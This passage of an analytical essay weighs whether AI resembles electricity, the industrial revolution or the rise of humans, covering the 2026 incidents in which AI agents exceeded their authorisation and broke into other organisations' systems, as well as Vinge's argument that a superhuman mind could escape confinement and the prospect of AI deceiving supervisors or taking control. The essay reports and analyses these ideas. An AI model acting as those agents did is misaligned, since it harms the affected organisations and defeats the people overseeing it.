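2. A modest biological difference from other apes was enough to have enormous effects.
3. AI could exceed humans in the abilities that gave them their position.
4. AI could therefore come to hold the position that humans hold now.

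Ngo's version also assumes that AIs will have goals that conflict with human ones. Without that assumption, the conclusion follows only if greater ability leads to control, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

### Individual brains or shared culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate because they learn from one another, rather than because individuals are clever, and that knowledge builds up over generations until nobody could have invented it alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They lived partly on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they did not know how to prepare the fern properly, and they wasted away.

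Henrich also cites tests in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but did far better at learning by watching someone else. These tests understate what an adult human brain can do, so they do not show that individual intelligence is unimportant. Still, people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before farming, and stayed few in number. AI Impacts, a research group, lists culture among its objections to the second-species argument.

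Hanson applied this to AI in his long dispute with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that if progress comes from many small pieces of knowledge spread across a society, one cleverly designed machine is unlikely to overtake everybody else. It would have to outdo the whole world economy, which has far more knowledge than any individual.

But AI systems can share knowledge too. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, and a developer can quickly copy the trained model. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and repeated self-improvement among many AGIs to be important on the way to superintelligence. A million copies that shared every discovery would have the advantage Henrich describes, without each new copy needing twenty years of teaching.

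This reply works only if AI adds to culture as well as absorbing it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups today's models with inventions like print and markets, which pass on and organise what people have thought. It says that such technologies depend on people's existing abilities to act in a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and set new goals. On this view, a language model is closer to a library than to a new species. The library comparison fits a chatbot that summarises textbooks better than an agent that runs an experiment and plans the next one. Anthropic found that Claude's research decisions are now often better than those of the company's own researchers. This suggests that AI is starting to add knowledge in at least one field, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

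Henrich's objection therefore changes the first premise but does not refute the argument. The important ability is building on shared knowledge, which a population of AI systems might have even if no single system were exceptionally intelligent.

### What the jump from apes to humans predicts

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. The two lineages separated some six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yudkowsky concluded that the gap between an unimpressive AI and an overwhelming one might also be small, and that developers might cross it quickly.

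Small differences can matter this much if they cross a threshold. Second Thoughts uses the example of a virus. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with 100 people dies out after about 1,000 cases. If each infects 1.1 others, there will be about 1.4 million new cases in the hundredth round, provided enough people are left to infect. Culture may cross a similar threshold when a species begins to discover slightly more than it forgets in each generation. Its knowledge can then accumulate until it is able to build spacecraft, while a species just below the threshold never gets far.

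The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for being good at living as chimpanzees, not for being good at technology, and that the gap between them and humans is much smaller on the tasks chimpanzee life involves. Once technology began to matter for our ancestors' survival, they improved at it quickly because they started from almost nothing, just as someone new to exercise improves faster than an athlete who has trained for years.

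AI developers have tried to build useful systems from the start. Christiano therefore expects a fairly good AI scientist before a brilliant one, with no sudden leap between them. The small steps between recent models on Epoch's index fit this expectation.

Christiano's reply is weaker for abilities that developers do not directly train. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting text, and skills such as translation emerged partly as a by-product. An ability that matters for control, such as deceiving a supervisor, could also improve quickly without anyone aiming for it. Christiano accepts that an individual system can improve suddenly in training, but doubts that the field as a whole will.

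Christiano's objection is about how abruptly AI overtakes people. Even if this happens gradually, AI could still end up as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees. But a gradual change would give people more warning and weaker systems to practise on, neither of which the chimpanzees' ancestors had.

### Which abilities AI would need

AI Impacts notes that a calculator is better than everyone at sums but does not dominate anyone. To take over humanity's position, AI would have to be better than people at the right things. Ngo identifies these as the tasks people use to gain and keep control, such as coordinating complex societies and using advanced technology.

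*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects the idea that intelligence is a single line on which AI passes first animals and then people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, in combinations unlike those of any familiar mind. If they are right, there may be no clear date on which AI becomes "smarter than humans". An AI might design weapons better than any engineer but be unable to manage a project for a month. It would need human partners, and the danger would come from those partners.

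Such weaknesses offer lasting protection only if AI needs the missing abilities to gain control and developers cannot supply them. Second Thoughts expects AI eventually to become more adaptable than people and to learn new jobs faster than displaced workers can. One reader of its essay objected that current AI does not improve this way. His father had tried to transcribe handwritten documents with GPT-4o, but it produced gibberish, and no retraining by the user would have helped. He had to wait for Gemini 3, which could do the task. This example suggests that the range of things AI can do is growing, but that developers are still the ones extending it.

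Advocates of the argument think AI could exceed people by a wide margin. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, starts with speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about 100 times. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to match one neural spike, AI could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, completing a year's thought in under an hour. The page presents this as an illustration, not a prediction. Comparing single components shows little about how many of them a whole mind would need. Vinge doubted that speed was enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

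On some tasks, it may also be impossible to do much better than people already do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. Scott Alexander replied that human evolution on the savanna put no pressure on people to forecast as well as possible, so it would be odd if they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that modern forecasters owe their skill to training, data and tools, and can improve as those do.

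*The Power of Intelligence* questions the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited, but grants that it would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the limit. An AI would not need to excel at everything to overtake humans, though. If elections are mostly unpredictable, for example, an AI that forecast them no better than people do could still pull ahead through better engineering or hacking.

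### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They prefer to look at power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, while people's power has increased enormously through tools and knowledge. They expect AI to be another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use AI themselves.

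This works only while people contribute something to the partnership. In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to see what they could achieve together. Such teams beat the best programs in the following decade, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. If the same happened in business or war, the people "using AI" would own the system but no longer make the decisions.

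Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and they argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it requires no technical breakthrough. Computer security already supplies methods, such as giving each program access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of human work.

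Vinge thought that confining a superhuman mind was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Each hour for the captors would give the prisoner 114 years to plan an escape. He added that rules strict enough to be effective would make a system clearly less capable, so competition would favour systems without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with part of this. They write that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the person will either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. But they think other forms of oversight would reduce a system's usefulness much less, so the disagreement is largely about how much usefulness is lost to supervision. Few firms or governments will have much reason to give up supervision if a supervised system can do 99% of what an unsupervised one can,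 but some will probably give it up if it halves a system's usefulness.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) calls the view of AI as a tool "deeply wrong" and says that gradual early effects do not prove AI will resemble past technologies. Yet it also urges the United States and the West to keep control over AI's direction, which assumes that somebody will still be able to control it.

### People build AI and choose which systems survive

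The largest difference between AI and a new species is that people deliberately shape AI. Developers choose what to train a system for, test how it behaves before release and withdraw versions they dislike, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. This suggests comparing AI instead with domestic animals such as dogs, which people bred from wolves by keeping the animals that suited them.

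Breeding also shows the limits of this kind of control. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, Ngo argues that the score developers use in training is a tool for shaping a system's motives, not a full description of what they want, and that it may shape those motives badly. In his conclusion, he adds that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, and that those goals will sometimes grow in scope.

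Dogs also never became better than their owners at breeding dogs. AI already writes code for its successors, and if it takes over choosing what to train and how to test it, human selection will matter less. Buyers and competitors do some of the selecting too. Vinge believed that the economic and military advantages of superhuman AI were so compelling that, even if every government feared it, a ban would only ensure that someone else built it first. This seems too strong, since states have limited other useful weapons, but the pressure he describes is a reason not to assume that the most controllable systems will win.

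Ngo's condition that nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent the outcome is important because people can influence AI in a way that no animal could influence people. The argument gives no basis for predicting whether they will do so.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. In some cases, the agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests.

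These incidents make "tool" a poor description of such agents, because a tool cannot continue a job by a route its owner has ruled out. The incidents also make it harder to believe that control is easy, because even the developers, who know these systems better than anyone, did not prevent them. In one case, the victim disclosed an attack before the developer had discovered that its own agents were responsible.

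But the incidents do not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own or wanted to take power from anyone. They were working on tasks developers had given them, and in some cases the developer had set up the test wrongly. People also stopped the agents and paused some of the companies' work afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe the incidents as ordinary security failures that better security might prevent. Agents that kept escaping as safeguards improved, or that tried to stop people from switching them off, would challenge their view more seriously.

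### States and companies as earlier non-human agents

People already share the world with states and companies, which are powerful agents that pursue goals, outlive their members and can do things no person could do alone. Some have been very hard to control. The English East India Company began as a group of merchants in 1600 and came to rule much of India with its own army, until the British government took over in 1858.

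If agents such as states and companies counted as a second species, the change Ngo fears would have happened long ago. It would also be less frightening, since people have learned to restrain them with elections, courts and competition, though with great sacrifice and many failures.

However, states and companies act only through people. An army needs soldiers to obey, a tax office needs clerks, and a company needs employees. These people can strike, leak documents or refuse to fire on a crowd, and governments have fallen because enough of them did. An AI system that controlled robots and computers would not need this cooperation. If a state replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI, it would also be free of this restraint, even if a human ruler still gave the orders. Its citizens might then have no more influence than they would under an AI ruler.

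### AI that does all the research under human direction

Suppose AI does every step of scientific research, from proposing a hypothesis to running the experiment, while people choose the goals, such as a malaria vaccine or cheaper steel, and can reject the results. The effects might be much larger than those of the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz would put them at level 10 if the AI were smarter than people, even if people stayed in control.

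By the standard of control, though, this change is not comparable to the rise of humans. In a comparable change, what happened to people would depend mainly on decisions they neither made nor could overturn. Researchers might lose their work and standing, but a society that can still refuse a new technology has control over its future that gorillas lack.

The case is harder to judge if humans are only formally in charge. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan as expecting AI systems that act as oracles, to which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions. Executives are still in charge if they understand the advice and sometimes reject it, but they have little real choice if they cannot judge it and their companies would fail without it. Vinge imagined that even in a good outcome, people who stayed unaltered might be given "the appearance of being masters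 of godlike slaves".

No single decision would mark the move from one situation to the other. People could test which one they were in by overruling the AI on something important and seeing whether they could cope with the consequences. A hospital has kept control if it can still treat patients after switching off its AI, which it can't do if it has no doctors left. The same test applies to governments, and it becomes harder to carry out as the people who used to do the work retire.

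## How the choice of comparison changes forecasts and decisions

A forecaster's choice of comparison sets their starting probability before they look at any evidence about AI. It also affects which dangers they think governments should prepare for.

### Starting probabilities

The shifts to farming and to industry are two great transitions in about 10,000 years, or one every 5,000 years. That implies about a 0.4% chance of one in any 20-year period. General-purpose technologies are far more frequent. Counting steam, electricity and computers, there have been three since Watt's patent in 1769, which implies about a one in five chance of a new one in 20 years. Including cars and the internet raises the chance to about one in three. The rise of humans happened once in some 300,000 years, which would imply a chance of about 1 in 15,000, but a single event is hardly enough to estimate a frequency.

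In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, which is 25 times the historical figure of 0.4%. He mentioned the two transitions, but only to argue that another would not be unprecedented. Moving from 0.4% to 10% raises the odds from 1:249 to 1:9. To justify that, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 28 times as likely if transformative AI is coming as if it isn't. The factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two observations that each favour transformative AI by a factor of five would almost be enough. But good results in mathematics, programming and biology may all come from the same model, and would then count for much less than three separate observations.

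Karnofsky's evidence was hard for others to check. The survey he considered most useful implied a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human professions by 2024 or 2034, depending on the averaging method, but he thought the respondents had answered more or less off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations about the remaining technical problems with three researchers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would produce a probability of at least 1%. Evidence that favours transformative AI by a factor of 2.5 would justify that figure.

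Forecasters have much more public evidence today, and they expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. The experts may have learned a great deal in that year, but a shift this large also suggests that their answers are unstable.

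Anyone who accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology can start from the share of such technologies that brought about a transition. If steam counts and electricity, computers, cars and the internet do not, the share is one in five, which is higher than Karnofsky's 10% even before considering further evidence about AI. But steam was one of many advances behind the industrial revolution and made its main contribution late, so a strict historian might say that no single technology has brought about a transition.

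The 0.4% figure is also based on the assumption that transitions are equally likely in every century, although the world now has far more people, researchers and money than in 5000 BCE. One can allow for this by counting doublings of world output instead of years. On DeLong's preferred figures, output doubled about nine times between the start of farming and 1800, and about eight more times by 2000. If transitions come once every nine doublings, and output keeps doubling every 23 years as it does now, the chance of one in the next 20 years is about 9%. That is close to Karnofsky's estimate, but it depends on a single interval between two events and on rough guesses about ancient populations.

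Others read the historical record as a sign that change is about to slow down. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) fits a curve to major milestones in history and puts the present at the curve's peak. It forecasts a smaller milestone after AI, in about 2050. However, the method counts AI as a milestone, dated 2023, before anyone knows what AI's effects will be, and it takes the size of that milestone from the fitted curve. It therefore can't show whether AI is as important as the other milestones.

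### Expected impact

A forecaster can combine several comparisons by multiplying the probability of each by the size of its impact and adding the results. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave probabilities of 35%, 24% and 11% to levels 8, 9 and 10 of Silver's scale. If level 8 counts as 1 unit of impact and each further level is ten times as large, the three levels contribute 0.35, 2.4 and 11 units. Level 10 is the least likely but makes up 80% of the total. With the superforecasters' probabilities, it makes up 76%.

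The total is nearly 14 units, equivalent to a little over level 9, although the experts' mean level is about 8. Halving the probability of level 10 would reduce the total by 40%, compared with about 1% for level 8. Someone who accepts this calculation should therefore spend most of their time on level 10, which most experts consider unlikely.

Silver chose the factor of ten rather than measuring it. The table shows how much depends on that choice. The last row uses the factor by which an earthquake's energy rises with each step of the Richter scale.

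| Each level multiplies impact by | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Level 10's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 11 | 80% |
| 32 | 0.35 | 7.7 | 113 | 93% |

Even with a factor of 2, level 10 contributes more than level 8, so the case for taking the extreme outcome seriously is fairly robust. Concentrating on it almost exclusively is justified only if the factor is about ten or more.

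The calculation also ignores whether the impact is good or bad. If a level 10 outcome is equally likely to be very good or very bad, as in Silver's chart, the gains and losses cancel out in an estimate of whether people should want AI at all, but both count in an estimate of how much effort to put into steering it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about direction separately, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42.0% of the public. But respondents who expect a good outcome may be thinking of something like electricity, so these answers are weak evidence about level 10. The questions in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* are more relevant. They cover the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people and the chance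 that large economies slide into authoritarian rule.

Small probabilities are also hard to measure. The experts would average 11% if one in nine were certain of a level 10 impact and the rest ruled it out. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI risks because a sound estimate, they argue, needs either many similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and forecasters of AI risk have neither. This is a good reason to distrust the 11%, but it applies to a low figure as much as to a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use a reference class when they expect AI to spread over decades because electricity did.

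### What interest rates suggest

Investors lose money if they are wrong about the future, so their expectations may be better evidence than survey answers. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for these expectations in real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. When people are less willing to save, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract their money, so expectations of either explosive growth or extinction should push real interest rates up.

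The standard formula for the real interest rate is r = δ + γg, where g is the expected growth in consumption. δ (delta) measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If δ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. With growth still at 2%, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%.

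When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in a forum post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Investors who think transformative AI is unlikely may still give it a substantial probability. Suppose they see a 10% chance that a payment in 30 years will be worth nothing to them, because they will be dead or have everything they want. They would then pay 10% less for a bond that makes that payment, which would raise its return by only about 0.35 percentage points a year. Many other things can move interest rates that much. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be much harder to miss. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not think transformative AI is probable, but weak evidence against Karnofsky's 10%.

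Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested whether news about AI moves interest rates. They examined American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the returns bond buyers can expect, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, whereas the simplest version of the argument predicts that yields would rise.

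In their basic model, which sets γ at 2, the average release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The growth figure is hard to take literally, because all 30 declines, if permanent, would together cut annual growth by about 1.5 points, most of the 2% that rich countries normally achieve.

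Economists have proposed several other explanations:

- *Workers may fear for their wages.* Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, and other households want safe bonds.
- *The rich may save more.* If wealthy households receive most of the gains from AI and save much of them, the demand for safe bonds rises.
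- *The government may become safer to lend to.* The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that holders of government bonds are implicitly betting on productivity growth, which would improve the public finances.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of the study, separated models that anyone can download from those that stay on the developer's computers. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields rose around releases of downloadable models and fell around releases of the others. One possible reading is that investors expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely.

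*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts much higher interest rates than Chow and colleagues' argument alone supports. Maresca assumed that when AI arrives, each household will control a share of it in proportion to its wealth. Households therefore compete to become rich beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Maresca's two papers predict opposite movements in rates because they make different assumptions about who will own AI and who will buy bonds.

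Another objection to the original argument, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the effect of growth on saving depends on what the growth provides. Someone who expects AI to produce twice as many cars and holidays has less reason to save, but someone who expects it to produce an expensive treatment for ageing may save more to afford it.

Interest rates therefore can't settle which comparison is right. Explosive growth and extinction would both raise them, so even a large rise wouldn't show whether investors expected another industrial revolution or the end of human control. If Maresca's 2026 model is right, rates could stay low in either case.

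### What each comparison implies

The comparisons lead to different expectations about work, politics and the chance to correct mistakes. The table gives the usual implications of each comparison, and a forecaster could accept those in one row but reject those in another.

| | Electricity or the internet | The industrial revolution | The rise of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Decades, while firms reorganise | Two centuries, or about two decades at ten times the speed | The original gives almost no guidance |
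| Wages | People move to other tasks and pay keeps growing | Pay may lag behind output for decades, and some trades collapse | Pay may collapse if AI no longer needs human labour |
| Warning signs | Wider and heavier use, then higher productivity | Faster progress in many industries at once | People cannot overrule or switch off AI, even if growth looks ordinary |
| International power | Countries that spread AI through their economies gain | Countries that industrialise first can dominate the others | Power may pass from all states to AI systems |
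| Correcting mistakes | Many chances, one use at a time | Possible, but reform may come long after the harm | Possibly none once people have lost control |

The three comparisons imply different strategies for a country that does not lead in AI research. If AI is like electricity, such a country can do well by helping its firms adopt systems developed elsewhere. If AI is like the industrial revolution, a delay of a few years could leave it permanently poorer or dependent on other countries. If AI is like the rise of humans, overtaking the leader may not help, because whichever country leads could also lose control of AI.

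The last row matters most for policy. Governments learned to regulate cars largely from accidents, which works when each accident is small compared with the society learning from it.

### Resilience, preparation and prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They compare AI with the internet, where worms and other attacks caused billions of dollars of damage. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, people mostly responded by improving software, testing it automatically and paying those who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because an attacker needs these even with an AI's advice. They also favour competition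 and cautious support for models that anyone can download, so that defenders have good tools and no company becomes too powerful.

They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. According to the essay, downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. To keep restrictions effective, governments might have to license every release and control what researchers publish. Restrictions could also leave many users dependent on a few permitted models, so that one flaw could affect them all.

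Those who expect change on the scale of the industrial revolution have more reason to prepare for rapid change. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume there is a real possibility of transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, within ten years. They would avoid strict rules for now but build the government's ability to make good ones by hiring experts, evaluating models and collecting confidential reports from developers. They think the burden on companies would be small. An American reporting rule that the government later abandoned would have required about five firms to send an email every few months.

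They also want rules that officials can update. A 2024 California bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the best systems of the time. A threshold written into law would soon have excluded models it was meant to cover.

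Winter and Bullock's case for spending is less convincing. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit, since a 5% chance of helping with such an important change would justify the cost. But the same reasoning would support thousands of projects at once. Governments have a limited number of capable officials, so they still have to decide which projects are most likely to help.

Preparing for an industrial revolution also means helping people whose jobs disappear. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) recommends rapid retraining and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. British hand-loom weavers had neither form of help. Wage insurance would cost little if AI resembled the internet, because few people would claim it. But it would do nothing to keep people in control of AI.

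People who compare AI with a new species put prevention ahead of resilience, because they doubt that humans would still be in charge after the damage and able to learn from it. They therefore have reason to support licences for the most powerful systems, limits on the spread of chips and models, or an agreement to slow development. Governments can watch every organisation able to build such systems if there are only a few.

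Central control of AI models conflicts directly with resilience. It makes supervision easier, but it may also produce the concentrated power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. A downloadable model gives defenders a tool that no company can take away, but nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise can remove this conflict. They are clearly right when the decision is whether to publish a particular model, because a government must either allow publication or prevent it.

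Different comparisons can apply to different dangers. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks that risks such as cyberattacks may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about the remedy but accept that attackers don't have to wait for offices to reorganise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about safety.

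### Measures that suit all three

Some measures, such as mandatory reporting of serious incidents, are useful whichever comparison turns out to be right. If AI is like the internet, the reports help companies fix faulty products. If it is like the industrial revolution, they show regulators which industries are changing faster than their safety rules. If it is like a new species, they may give the first sign that AI agents are evading supervision.

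Several other proposals pass the same test:

- Developers publish how they assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful systems, and independent auditors check whether they do it.
- The law protects employees who report dangers and outside researchers who look for them.
- Governments employ people who can test AI systems and share the results with other agencies and allies.
- Hospitals, power companies and small public bodies get help to defend their computers.

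Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the debate support transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers. In May 2026 they wrote that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action on these measures. They blame the difficulty of coordinating many agencies and the legislature, which makes a single presidential order look attractive. In their guide they say that agreeing on policies matters more than agreeing on beliefs. They also pursued agreement on policy in their joint essay with the AI 2027 team.

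Most of these measures provide information, which is useful only if someone acts on it in time. One solution is an if-then rule, which Winter and Bullock include among their flexible rules. For example, a government might announce in advance that it will require secure storage for any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability. People who disagree about whether a model will ever pass can still agree on the rule. But they would first have to agree on the test, and a test designed for one danger may miss another.

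### How analogies steer policy

Comparisons also affect policy because they suggest solutions as well as describe the problem. A politician who calls AI the new nuclear weapon tends to think of inspectors and treaties, while one who calls it the new internet tends to think of entrepreneurs and light regulation. Either politician might also choose the comparison because they already favour the policy.

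Comparisons to nuclear technology have been used to support different policies. Winter and Bullock use nuclear weapons to argue that some regulation is unavoidable, since hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy them. They also describe the view that excessive regulation of nuclear power cost many lives by prolonging air pollution. Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to argue against controls on AI, because nuclear controls depended on uranium. Each argument relies on a different feature of nuclear technology, so a government considering the comparison still has to find out which of those features AI shares.

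The history of the internet is just as mixed. Winter and Bullock praise the American government's hands-off approach in the internet's early years. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the same government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. But this example shows only that one feared technology was worth releasing. If releasing another turns out to be a mistake, nobody can undo it.

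Makrehchi argues for using several comparisons at once. He compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the industrial revolution for its effects on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how it spreads. He recommends independent audits and export controls based on the nuclear comparison, and training and competition policy based on the industrial revolution. The history of computing leads him to expect that many people will use AI while a few companies produce it.

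Makrehchi also proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the usual pattern: whether simple trends still predict its performance, whether it improves itself without human oversight, whether audits reliably reduce harm, whether chips, energy and data still limit it, and whether law and labour markets can adapt within years. These tests are more useful than the comparisons themselves because the result of each could change next year. But he sets no thresholds, so two people could look at the same audits and disagree about whether they reliably reduce harm.

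None of his three comparisons covers a new species, and he maintains that societies have absorbed every great disruption so far. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. European states and markets absorbed it, but the Aztec state did not survive, so the record of successful adaptation he cites depends partly on whose institutions he counts.

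Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that anyone who combines their account with AI 2027 may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the two assume different causes of change. The warning is fair for a single scenario, since it would make little sense to predict that factories will take decades to adopt AI and also that AI will run them all by 2030. But a forecaster can, without inconsistency, give one account a 70% probability of being right and the other 30%.

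Researchers can also drop the comparisons and measure AI directly. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their set of tests for AI agents into an early warning system, which should detect when agents reach the levels of ability needed for large effects in particular fields. Someone still has to choose the fields and the levels. A researcher who compares AI to electricity will probably look for agents that can do a clerk's job reliably, while one who compares it to a new species will look for agents that can copy themselves to another computer.
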